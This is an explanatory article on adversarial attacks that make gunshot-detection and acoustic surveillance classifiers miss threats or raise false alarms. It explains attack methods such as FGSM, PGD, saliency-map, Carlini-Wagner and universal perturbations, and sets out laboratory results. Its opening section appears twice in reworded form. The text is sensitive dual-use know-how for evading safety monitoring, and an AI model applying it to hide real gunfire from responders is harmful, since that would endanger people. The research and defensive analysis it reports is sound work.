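# Adversarial attacks that make gunshots and other threatening sounds classify as benign

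## How acoustic surveillance recognises a gunshot and what an attacker could gain

Acoustic surveillance uses microphones and software to detect sounds that signal danger, such as gunfire, explosions or breaking glass, and to alert someone who can respond. Police use it in cities, armies in the field, and wildlife reserves against poachers. In most recent systems, a neural network classifies the sounds. Engineers train the network on labelled recordings until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for it.

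An attacker can make a network of this kind mislabel a recording by adding a small, specially computed change called an adversarial perturbation, sometimes with little audible difference. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), an early study of the problem for everyday sounds, gives the example of a surveillance system that labels an explosion as benign. How realistic this threat is depends on how the system works and what the attacker does to it.

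### From microphone to alert

*A New Approach to Real Time Impulsive Sound Detection for Surveillance Applications* (Arslan, 2019) describes the usual chain of a microphone and digitiser, a detection stage, feature extraction, and recognition. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a prototype of such a system for wildlife reserves, in which each unit has six microphones and a small processor.

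The microphones in a gunshot detector convert air pressure into 48,000 numbers per second. Running a neural network on all of them would waste electricity, so a trigger that needs little computation runs first. It filters out low-frequency hum, cuts the signal into pieces of about a millisecond and looks for a sudden jump in signal power, which a gunshot or a slammed door can produce. The trigger discards likely echoes of the previous bang and passes the remaining sounds to the network.

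The software then cuts the clip into short frames, typically 20 to 100 milliseconds long (Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues, 2021, *Sound Event Detection*), and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. These measurements form a spectrogram when set side by side. Most systems then group the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing does, and take the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result is the log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency band along the other.

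In *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification*, Gurny and Quinn (2026) reviewed the literature and found that the log-Mel spectrogram was the dominant input. It also did best in their own test, classifying gunshot recordings into 21 calibers with 96.66% accuracy, against 95.81% for plain spectrograms and 85.24% for Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compressed summary of the log-Mel grid. Their best setting used 128 bands and started a new frame every 256 samples, which at 48,000 samples per second gives about 24,000 numbers for each second of sound. Wang and colleagues instead chose MFCCs, with only 650 numbers per second, because their network has to run on a tiny processor.

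The network passes these numbers through several layers of learned filters and outputs one score per class. Wang and colleagues use two classes, "gunshot" and "other", with positive scores that add up to one. The decision rule varies by system. Some systems take the class with the highest score. Others apply a threshold, which *Sound Event Bounding Boxes* (2024) describes as the minimum confidence that triggers a detection.

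The rule a system uses to raise an alert affects how much an attacker must change the sound. Suppose the system alerts only when the gunshot score reaches 0.9, and a clean gunshot scores 0.95. A change that lowers the score to 0.85 stops the alert, although "gunshot" is still by far the highest-scoring class. If the system instead acted on the highest-scoring class, the same change would not stop the alert.

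If the score is high enough, each unit compares the arrival times at its microphones to work out the direction of the sound. A central processor uses the directions from several units to locate the source and sends the location to the authorities.

### Why gunshots stand out, and what resembles them

A gun's main sound is the muzzle blast, the pressure wave from hot gas leaving the barrel. Maher (2025), in *Measured directionality of firearm muzzle blast sounds for audio forensic analysis*, recorded ten firearms from three metres away, with the gun and microphones raised high enough that the blast ended before its echo from the ground arrived. The blast starts with a very short, strong spike and ends within a few milliseconds. Straight ahead of the barrel, the level ranged from about 115 decibels for a .22 rifle to about 150 for the loudest weapons.

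Such an abrupt onset spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies. Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, expect a good recording to show content up to 24 kHz, the highest frequency that 48,000 samples per second can capture. Singh and Zhuang (2022) observed in *Measurements, Analysis, Classification, and Detection of Gunshot and Gunshot-like Sounds* that most of the energy is at much lower frequencies. A close gunshot therefore appears on a spectrogram as a sudden vertical stripe, strongest at the bottom, with a fading tail.

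Sensors in the field rarely record such a clean signal. Maher found the same gun up to 20 decibels quieter from behind than from the front, and ordinary sampling rates weaken the initial spike or miss it. A city sensor may be 500 metres or more from the shooter, with walls reflecting the sound on the way. In Singh and Zhuang's collection, most gunshots lasted about 0.3 seconds, around a hundred times as long as a muzzle blast, so echoes presumably make up much of what a classifier learns from.

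Fireworks and backfires can be mistaken for gunshots because they are small explosions too. Distance and echo blur the details that distinguish them, leaving a loud, abrupt, short sound with a decaying tail. Gurny and Quinn also list construction work as a common source of confusion, and note that such a brief sound gives a classifier little information.

Singh and Zhuang tried to measure how closely other sounds resemble gunshots. They collected 250 clips each of gunshots and nine similar sounds and compared the class averages on two informative features. Popping plastic bags were closest to gunshots, at a distance of 0.28, followed by door knocks (0.70) and car backfires (0.85). Fireworks were farther off at 1.32, about as far as thunder. The firework clips included long displays and city ambience as well as single bangs, so their average is a poor guide to how closely one firecracker resembles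 a gunshot.

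## How acoustic surveillance recognises a gunshot and what an attacker could gain

Acoustic surveillance uses microphones and software to detect sounds that signal danger, such as gunfire, explosions or breaking glass, and to alert someone who can respond. Police use it in cities, armies in the field, and wildlife reserves against poachers. In most recent systems, a neural network classifies the sounds. Engineers train the network on labelled recordings until its output matches the labels, rather than writing rules for it.

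An attacker can make networks of this kind mislabel a recording by making a small, calculated change to it, called an adversarial perturbation, which is sometimes barely audible. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), an early study of such attacks on everyday sounds, gives the example of a surveillance system that labels an explosion as benign. How realistic that threat is depends on how the systems work and what an attacker does to them.

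### From microphone to alert

*A New Approach to Real Time Impulsive Sound Detection for Surveillance Applications* (Arslan, 2019) describes the usual chain: a microphone and digitiser, a detection stage, feature extraction, and recognition. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) presents a prototype for wildlife reserves that follows this chain, with six microphones and a small processor in each unit.

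The microphones turn air pressure into a stream of 48,000 numbers per second. Running a neural network on all of them would waste energy, so a trigger that needs little computation runs first. It filters out low-frequency hum, cuts the signal into pieces of about a millisecond and checks for a sudden jump in power, which either a gunshot or a slammed door can produce. The trigger discards jumps that are likely echoes of the previous bang and passes the others to the classifier.

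The software then cuts the clip into short frames, typically 20 to 100 milliseconds long (Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues, 2021, *Sound Event Detection*), and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. These measurements form a spectrogram when placed side by side in time order. Most systems then group the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing does, and take the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result is the log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency band along the other.

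Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification*, found that the log-Mel spectrogram was the most widely used input in the literature. In their own test, which sorted gunshot recordings into 21 calibers, it reached 96.66% accuracy, compared with 95.81% for plain spectrograms and 85.24% for Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compressed summary of the log-Mel spectrogram. Their best setting used 128 bands and started a new frame every 256 samples. At 48,000 samples per second, that produces about 24,000 numbers for each second of sound. Wang and colleagues use MFCCs instead, with only 650 numbers per second, in a network small enough for a low-power processor.

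The network passes these numbers through layers of learned filters and outputs one score per class. The prototype has two classes, "gunshot" and "other", whose scores add up to one. The decision rule in some systems is to take the class with the highest score. Others apply a threshold, which *Sound Event Bounding Boxes* (2024) describes as the minimum confidence that triggers a detection.

How far an attacker must lower the gunshot score depends on the decision rule. If an operator sets the threshold at 0.9 and a clean gunshot scores 0.95, lowering the score to 0.85 stops the alert, even though "gunshot" is still by far the highest-scoring class. Under the highest-score rule, the same change would not stop the alert.

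If the prototype's classifier recognises a gunshot, the unit compares the times at which the sound reached each of its microphones. A central processor works out the direction of the shot from each unit, uses these directions to locate it, and sends the position to the authorities.

### Why gunshots stand out, and what resembles them

The main sound of a gunshot is the muzzle blast, the pressure wave from hot gas leaving the barrel. In *Measured directionality of firearm muzzle blast sounds for audio forensic analysis*, Maher (2025) recorded ten firearms from three metres away, with the gun and microphones raised high enough that the blast ended before its echo from the ground arrived. The blast starts with a very short, strong spike and ends within a few milliseconds. Straight ahead of the barrel, the level ranged from about 115 decibels for a .22 rifle to about 150 for the loudest weapons.

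Such an abrupt onset spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies. Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, expect a good recording to show content up to 24 kHz, the highest frequency that 48,000 samples per second can capture. Singh and Zhuang (2022) observed in *Measurements, Analysis, Classification, and Detection of Gunshot and Gunshot-like Sounds* that most of the energy is at much lower frequencies. A close gunshot therefore appears on a spectrogram as a sudden vertical stripe, strongest at the bottom, with a fading tail.

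Sensors in the field rarely get a clean recording of a gunshot. Maher found that some guns were up to 20 decibels quieter from behind than from the front, and ordinary sampling rates weaken or miss the initial spike. A city sensor may be 500 metres or more from the shooter, with walls reflecting the sound on the way. Most gunshots in Singh and Zhuang's clips lasted about 0.3 seconds, perhaps a hundred times as long as a muzzle blast, so much of the sound a classifier learns from is presumably echo.

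Fireworks and backfires can be mistaken for gunshots because they are small explosions too. Once distance and echo have blurred the details, all three are loud, abrupt, short sounds with a decaying tail. Gurny and Quinn also list construction work as a source of confusion, and point out that such a brief sound gives a classifier little information.

To estimate how closely other sounds resemble gunshots, Singh and Zhuang took 250 clips each of gunshots and nine similar sounds and compared the class averages on two informative features. Popping plastic bags were closest to gunshots, at a distance of 0.28, followed by door knocks (0.70) and car backfires (0.85). Fireworks were farther away at 1.32, about as far as thunder. This doesn't rule out a close resemblance between a single firecracker and a gunshot, because the firework average also included long displays and city ambience.

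In an earlier experiment, described in *Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events*, Singh, Zhuang and Pawani (2021) trained a network on UrbanSound8K, a public collection of ten kinds of city sound that includes gunshots but no popping plastic bags. The network labelled 75% of bag pops as gunshots. It had to assign every sound to one of the ten classes, so it could not label a pop as "none of these". A second network, trained on two classes, gunshots and bag pops, misclassified only 2 of 57 unseen pops, though it also missed 4 of 43 gunshots.

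### Labelling a clip and searching a recording

Sound event classification gives one label to a short recording. Sound event detection finds which events occur in a continuous recording and when each starts and ends. *Revisiting SSL for sound event detection* (2025) treats detection as two tasks in one, naming the sounds present and locating their boundaries in time. (Gunshot researchers often use the words differently: for Gurny and Quinn, detection means establishing that someone fired a gun, and classification means working out what kind.)

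A detector outputs a table of scores with a row for every frame and a column for every class, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. Several classes can be active at once, such as a dog barking while glass breaks. Mesaros and colleagues explain that the software may then discard events too short to be plausible and fill small gaps in longer ones.

Attacking a detector therefore differs from fooling a classifier. To hide breaking glass, the attacker has to suppress its score in nearly every frame where it sounds, or in enough of them that the clean-up step discards the rest. Changes elsewhere in the table may reveal the attack. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented what they believe to be the first attack on detectors of overlapping sounds. Earlier experiments on everyday sounds mostly concerned classification, and their results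 do not automatically apply to detectors.

### One device or many

An alarm in a house or shop may depend on one classifier in one location. Su and colleagues imagine a break-in in which the attacker stops such a system from detecting a forced door or breaking glass. If the building has no other way to detect intruders, fooling that classifier defeats the alarm.

Hiding a shot from a network of sensors in a city or a reserve is harder than hiding it from a single sensor. Each sensor picks up the sound from a different distance and direction, with different echoes, so a perturbation that works at one microphone may do nothing at the next. The attacker also has to either tamper with the data after the microphone or add sound to the air at the moment of the shot. Most laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty by editing a sound file.

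### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when a threatening sound raises no alert. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a harmless sound raises one. Arslan describes a trade-off between the two, in which a high threshold misses dangerous sounds and a low one lets through sounds nobody is interested in.

Gunshot detectors commonly miss shots and mistake other sounds for them even when nobody is attacking the system. In their final test, Wang and colleagues' detector missed 25 of 138 gunshots and flagged 17 of 140 other sounds. *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring* reports a live-fire trial in dense rainforest, where an early version of the algorithm detected about 57% of 65 shots fired at ranges up to 800 metres. The effect of an attack has to be judged against these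 ordinary error rates.

A hiding attack causes a missed detection by making a threatening sound classify as benign. The attacker mainly gains time, because guards, police or rangers set out late or not at all.

A false-alarm attack, which makes a benign sound classify as threatening, benefits an attacker less directly. Singh and colleagues point out that officers responding to a burst plastic bag cannot attend a real emergency, and someone could arrange that on purpose. Repeated false alarms could also lead an operator to raise the detection threshold or stop taking alerts seriously. Either reaction produces more missed detections, so a false-alarm attack might eventually hide real gunshots without altering their sound.

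### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "dog bark". In a two-class system the difference disappears, because the only wrong label for a gunshot is "other". With more classes, an untargeted attack that turns a gunshot into an explosion counts as a success, even though the alarm still goes off. The most relevant measure for surveillance is therefore how often a threatening sound is classified as benign.

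Attacks on detectors can be even more specific, targeting a chosen event in a chosen stretch of time. Su and colleagues either delete the event from the detector's output ("Mute") or insert one that never happened ("Mirage"), while trying to leave the rest of the output unchanged. When the event is a threatening sound, Mute is a hiding attack and Mirage is a false-alarm attack.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to the sound changes the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have these parameters. Some black-box attackers can submit sounds and see the labels the model returns. Others have to build their own model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real one.

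Researchers who attack their own copy of a model usually have white-box access, which outsiders attacking a commercial system usually lack. Gurny and Quinn note that little public information exists about the internal design of ShotSpotter, the most widely deployed gunshot detection system. This secrecy makes the system harder to attack, but it also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check how well the system would resist an attack.

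### Perturbation, masking and playback

People use the word "attack" for three different things, but only a computed perturbation is adversarial in the strict sense. The attacker calculates it against a particular model, or a stand-in for it, and it works because of its shape. Random noise with the same energy usually has much less effect. A convincing experiment therefore also tests random noise of equal energy, since otherwise the added noise alone might explain the wrong labels.

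Masking means drowning out one sound with another. Danaei (2021), in *Gunshot Detection in Wildlife using Deep Learning*, mixed gunshots with savanna sounds, rain and thunder, and recognition got worse as the signal-to-noise ratio (the energy of the gunshot relative to the added sound) fell. These were ordinary background sounds, not noise computed to fool the model. An attacker could do the same with a loud machine and no knowledge of the model, but masking noise has to be loud, so people nearby can easily notice it.

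Playback, which means playing a recorded gunshot through a loudspeaker, can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a real shot. Wang and colleagues used a loudspeaker in place of a gun throughout their field experiments, and their network located it with an average error below 6.5 metres over an area of about 25,000 square metres. Checking where a sound came from therefore does not protect against playback, because the network finds the loudspeaker's real position. However, the researchers note that their loudspeaker reproduced neither the shock wave of a bullet nor the directional pattern of a gun, and a more demanding system might use such cues to tell the two apart. Retraining the classifier on perturbed sounds would not help, because it is already correct to label a recorded gunshot "gunshot".

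## How a small change to a sound changes its label

Attacking a classifier uses much the same calculation as training one. During training, software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. It then works out how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker with white-box access keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the sound to lower the loss for a wrong label.

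### The targeted objective

Call the input x (a log-Mel spectrogram, for example), the label the attacker wants t, and the loss that the network would have if t were correct L(x, t). The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score for t. If a two-class network gives a gunshot 0.999 for "gunshot" and 0.001 for "other", the loss for "other" is 6.9. It drops to 0.69 when the two scores are equal, which is the point where the label is about to change. A targeted attack looks for the change δ that solves

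minimise L(x + δ, t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i.

The class t is benign in a hiding attack and threatening in a false-alarm attack. The attack strength ε limits how much the attacker can change the sound, so the attacker can't replace the gunshot with a recording of birdsong.

When a classifier has more than two labels, some wrong labels are easier to reach than others. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) altered images of handwritten digits to produce each wrong label, and the hardest label needed a change about twice as large as the easiest. Someone hiding a gunshot can choose the easiest benign label, so an average over randomly chosen target labels may understate their chances of success.

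### A linear example

*Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (Ntalampiras, 2022) used spectrograms with 40 frequency bands and 30-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds. One second of audio fills 98 frames, so its spectrogram has 40 × 98 = 3,920 values.

A classifier with no layers would multiply each of the 3,920 values by a weight and add up the results, once with weights for "gunshot" and once with weights for "other". The "gunshot" sum minus the "other" sum is the score gap, which determines the confidence. A gap of 6.9 means 99.9% confidence in "gunshot", a gap of zero means 50%, and a gap below zero changes the label to "other".

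If the two sets of weights differ by 0.01 on average, ignoring signs, changing a single value by ε moves the gap by about 0.01ε, which is negligible. But the attacker can choose the direction of every change, raising the values that count towards "other" and lowering those that count towards "gunshot", so that all 3,920 effects add up. The gap then moves by 3,920 × 0.01 × ε = 39.2ε. Closing a gap of 6.9 takes an ε of about 0.18. If the system alerts only above a score of 0.9, an ε of 0.12 stops the alert by reducing the gap from 6.9 to 2.2.

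Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If every weight difference is 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 0.18 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the gap typically shifts by about 0.11, roughly one-sixtieth of the shift the attack causes.

Ntalampiras rescaled the spectrogram values by their spread, so the size of a 0.18 change depends on that spread. On a scale where one unit is one standard deviation, 0.18 is less than a fifth of the normal variation. For example, if the level in a band had a standard deviation of 10 decibels, the attack would change it by 1.8 decibels.

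This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the direction worst for the model, raised the error rate to 99%.

The effect of the attack grows with the number of inputs. With the same average weight difference, an attack on a spectrogram of 24,000 values, like the one Gurny and Quinn found best for gunshots, would need an ε of 0.03, while an attack on the 650 MFCC values in Wang and colleagues' prototype would need more than 1. This doesn't show that the prototype is safer, because a model with fewer inputs probably learns larger weights, and a change of one unit in an MFCC value isn't comparable to one unit in a spectrogram.

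### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each input value, but it has a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each value on the loss at the current input. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the gradient as if it were a set of fixed weights and taking one step. In its targeted form, their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

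The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε. The method limits how much any one value can change, but not how many values change. For the linear classifier above, it finds the best possible attack within that limit.

A linear model only approximates a real network, and researchers disagree about how closely. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind that explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the test counted the pieces along a straight line from a normal image to its FGSM version. The line crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did, whereas the linear explanation predicts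 that both images lie on the same piece.

Carlini and Wagner, however, took 1,000 images from each of two collections and followed a straight line from each image to an adversarial version made with their own attack. The raw score of the target class rose almost linearly along these lines (a correlation above 0.9). Both results can be true, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The linear example explains how many tiny changes add up, but it is not a reliable way to predict the ε needed to fool a particular network. Ntalampiras's trained network still recognised most attacked gunshots and car crashes as threats at ε = 1, over five times the value in the example.

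### Projected gradient descent

As the input changes, so does the gradient, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t))).

Here α is the step size and k is the step number. The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit, so PGD keeps changes within the same limit as FGSM but searches that range more thoroughly.

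The extra steps made a large difference in Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target labels, FGSM reached the target for only 42% of the images, even though they tried a range of ε values for each. An early form of the repeated method reached the target for every image, with a smaller average change.

An attack that moves step by step could still get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, although they couldn't rule out rare, much stronger solutions. Their experiments used images. For sound, the results are a reason to try PGD from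 several starting points, but they don't guarantee that it will find the worst case.

### Changing only a few values

The Jacobian saliency map attack limits the number of changed values instead of the size of each change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced it. Rather than the gradient of the loss, it uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each input value affects each class score. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a version that rates one input value at a time:

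Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and otherwise Sᵢ = 0.

Here aᵢ is the effect of raising value i on the target's score, and bᵢ is its combined effect on all the other scores. A value rates highly if raising it increases the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attack changes the highest-rated value, recalculates the ratings and repeats until the label changes or it has made a preset number of changes. In a two-class system whose scores add up to one, bᵢ is always −aᵢ, so the attack picks the value that raises the target's score fastest.

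Papernot and colleagues made a classifier assign their chosen label to handwritten digits in 97% of attempts, changing about 4% of the pixels on average. The proportion is similar in the linear example, where an attacker who can change individual values by three units can close the gap by changing about 230 of the 3,920 values, or 6%. With unequal weights, the attacker would need to change fewer values, because the attack would start with the most influential ones.

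A change to a few values can stand out more than a tiny change to all of them. In the spectrograms that Ntalampiras published, the attack mostly added new patches of energy, often at low frequencies, rather than altering existing ones. The attack did not change the label of the gunshot among these examples.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix ε in advance and then try to change the label. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Its best-known version limits the total size of the change, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, by solving

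minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest other Z(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z is the raw class scores, before the network converts them into values that add up to one. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as any other class is ahead of the target. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still changes the label. The margin κ makes the target class score clearly higher than the others, which a false-alarm attack needs when the system has a high alert threshold.

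Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for the objective f. The worst, based on the ordinary training loss, needed changes about three times as large as the best, yet it had been the most common choice until then. An attack with a poorly chosen objective can therefore fail even when a small adversarial change exists.

The same researchers built a version that limits the largest change, and Ntalampiras used it on gunshots. Penalising only the largest change doesn't work well, because the search shrinks one change while another grows. The researchers therefore penalised every change above a ceiling, and lowered the ceiling by a tenth each time all the changes fit beneath it.

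Results are hard to compare when attacks limit the change to a sound in different ways. Changing all 3,920 values by 0.18 and changing 40 of them by 1.8 give almost the same Euclidean norm, about 11. But the second changes about a hundredth as many values, and its largest change is ten times greater.

### From a spectrogram back to a sound

Ntalampiras altered the spectrogram directly, which assumes that the attacker can change it after the system computes it and before the network receives it. Someone who can only supply a sound file has to find a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and such a waveform may not exist.

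An attack that changes a spectrogram directly can produce one that no sound could have made, because the frames overlap. When a 30-millisecond frame starts every 10 milliseconds, the first 20 milliseconds of each frame are also in the previous frame, and the last 20 are also in the next. If both neighbours are silent, the frame between them must be silent too, but the attack can still add energy to that frame alone. Smaller changes can also make overlapping frames conflict, in less obvious ways.

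One remedy is to estimate a waveform whose spectrogram is close to the attacked one. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* describes earlier work on music genres that did this with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard method for turning spectrograms back into audio. Any remaining difference between the two spectrograms can undo part of the attack.

*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) avoids the conversion by attacking the waveform itself. The steps that turn a waveform into a log-Mel spectrogram are differentiable, so software can trace the gradient from the class scores back through the spectrogram to each audio sample. The attacker adds δ to the samples, so the result is already a playable sound. Here ε limits the change in a sample's amplitude, so it isn't comparable to an ε for a spectrogram.

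They tested four such attacks on 200 recordings of instruments and singing. For each attack, they looked for the settings that made the faintest change while still fooling the network on at least 150 recordings, and then on at least 180.

| Attack | SNR, at least 150 fooled | SNR, at least 180 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −7.7 dB | −24.8 dB (179 fooled) |
| PGD | 40.1 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner | 44.2 dB | 43.0 dB |
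| Carlini and Wagner, comparing spectra | 43.8 dB | 39.5 dB |

A negative SNR means the added change has more energy than the original sound. FGSM needed so much noise that its results are weak evidence about small perturbations. The two Carlini and Wagner versions did best with 180 recordings, although they had the harder task of producing a randomly chosen label, while FGSM and PGD could produce any wrong one. By comparison, white noise at about 42 decibels lowered the network's accuracy only from 83.5% to 79%.

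Some classifiers work directly on the waveform, without computing a spectrogram. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* compared waveform and spectrogram versions of one network, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed a stronger change to fool the waveform version (an SNR of 45.6 decibels, against 55.7 for the spectrogram version). Waveform models might therefore be harder to attack, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and both changes were very faint.

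### One change for many sounds

All the attacks so far calculate a separate change for each recording. That is no use against a gunshot that hasn't happened yet, since the attacker doesn't have the recording to work from. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change v that gives many different sounds the wrong label. In its targeted form, v has to satisfy

label(x + v) = t for at least a chosen share of sounds x, with the size of v below a limit.

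In the linear example, the best direction to change each value depends only on the weights, so the same perturbation is universal: it pushes every recording towards "other", although a gunshot classified with higher confidence needs a larger change. In a neural network, the best direction varies from sound to sound, so a universal perturbation can work only if the best directions for many sounds are similar enough.

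In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) found that adding the same small change, v, to many different sounds can make a classifier give them a chosen label. They compared two ways of calculating v. One goes through the training sounds in turn and, whenever v fails on a sound, adjusts it by the smallest amount that makes it work. The other adjusts v on batches of sounds, balancing its loudness against its failures. They calculated v from 1,000 city sounds and tested it on 874 others. With the batch method, v produced the chosen label for between 85% and 97% of the test sounds, depending on which of five classifiers they attacked. Even a v calculated from one recording worked about 60% of the time on the classifier they tried.

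The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact sound in advance. But Abdoli and colleagues had white-box access and added v directly to digital files.

### Faint is not the same as unnoticeable

Most of these experiments report the SNR to indicate how audible the change is. Abdoli and colleagues treat anything above about 20 decibels as acceptable, so the change can have up to a tenth of the original's average amplitude. Prinz and Flexer found changes at around 40 decibels hard to hear, or audible only as quiet, high-pitched noise, while changes at 16 decibels were noticeable. A network's label is hardly a mistake if a listener can't recognise the instrument either, and Prinz and Flexer considered the recordings at −25 decibels too distorted to be meaningful adversarial examples.

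The SNR is an average over the whole recording, which is a particular problem for gunshots. If a one-second clip has 0.3 seconds of gunshot followed by silence, a perturbation spread evenly across it at 40 decibels is fainter than the average suggests during the shot, at about 45 decibels, but nothing masks it during the silence. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* shows this in a glockenspiel recording, where the Carlini and Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end.

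Abdoli and colleagues also compare the loudest moment of the change with the loudest moment of the sound. For a gunshot, this can understate how audible the change is even further, because the initial spike is so strong that a clearly audible hiss would be small by comparison.

A loud sound can also hide a quieter one close to it in pitch and time. Some attacks on speech recognition use this to place changes where people are least likely to hear them. The last attack in the table uses a simpler method, comparing the spectra of the original and altered sounds at several resolutions to keep them similar. Carlini and Wagner, writing about images, noted that no measure of distance matches human perception perfectly.

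How much the perturbation's audibility matters also depends on who is listening. People near a real gunshot will hear it whatever label the classifier gives, so a hiding attack can succeed even if they also hear a hiss. A faint perturbation is more useful against someone who checks the recording afterwards, but that person would still hear the gunshot.

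## Laboratory attacks that hide threats or fake them

In the most direct test of attacks on a gunshot classifier, Ntalampiras (2022) trained a network to tell gunshots and car crashes from ordinary street noise, then tried both to cause false alarms and to hide threats. The best false-alarm attack worked on practically every sound, while the best hiding attack worked on about 15%. In 2025, Su and colleagues attacked detectors that search continuous recordings, and changed 82% of the targeted frames in one detector and 92% in another. The first result suggests that gunshots are hard to hide, and the second that an attacker can remove almost any sound, so comparing them requires knowing how each figure was obtained.

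### Three classes of sound

Ntalampiras took his recordings from professional sound-effects libraries. They totaled just under four hours: 166 minutes of urban background (passing cars and motorcycles, rain, wind, crowds), 38 minutes of gunshots and 33 minutes of car crashes. His network had about 2.2 million parameters, took log-Mel spectrograms as input and assigned each to one of these three classes. He divided the recordings into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until he had tested on every part.

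Without an attack, the network's accuracy averaged 99.1% across the three classes. It labelled 1.1% of car crashes as background and 0.8% of gunshots as car crashes, but it never labelled a gunshot as background or background as a threat. Clean studio recordings probably account for some of this accuracy.

He then attacked the test recordings with four methods from a public software library: FGSM, PGD, the saliency map attack, and the version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that limits the largest change. An attempt counted as a success only if the network gave the label he wanted.

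Ntalampiras's figures are white-box results, because all four attacks calculate their changes from the network's gradients or its Jacobian. He nevertheless writes that the attacker must work without any knowledge of the model, and calls the attacks "agnostic" to it. An attacker without access to the model would have to rely on transfer from another model, which he left for future work, and would probably do worse.

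### Nearly perfect false alarms

The saliency map attack made nearly every background sound classify as a threat at ε = 0.1, the lowest strength Ntalampiras tried, and succeeded every time at 0.5. The total change stayed fairly small because the attack alters few values. In one published example, a small patch of extra energy is enough to make the sound of a motorcycle engine classify as a threat.

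FGSM and PGD succeeded at similar rates, far less often than the saliency map attack, and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded least often. This order is unusual. For instance, Prinz and Flexer found that the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled their instrument classifier with far fainter changes than FGSM did.

Success also barely changed as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, although the changes to the spectrograms grew steadily. The saliency map attack had no room to improve, but the other three did. A limit of 0.5 allows every change that 0.1 does and many more, so a thorough search should have found more false alarms.

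### What the 15% measures

Hiding attacks succeeded more often as ε rose. FGSM had the highest success rate, about 15% at ε = 1. Ntalampiras did not test larger values because he considered the changes excessive. The saliency map attack, which was very effective at faking threats, was much less effective at hiding them.

An increase of 15% is large for this network, which missed only about one threat in 200, weighted by duration, when it wasn't under attack. But the field prototype that Wang and colleagues built missed slightly more than 15% of gunshots without any attack.

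Ntalampiras pooled gunshots with car crashes, so the 15% isn't a success rate for gunshots alone. Gunshots made up 54% of the threatening audio. If the number of attempts was proportional to duration, the same result could mean that FGSM hid 28% of the gunshots and no car crashes, or 32% of the car crashes and no gunshots. The paper's published examples don't show how the successes were split, because the saliency map attack failed on both the gunshot and the car crash.

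It is also unclear how different the attacked sounds would seem to a listener. The introduction to the experiments mentions a listening test, but the paper gives no results.

### Are gunshots hard to smooth away?

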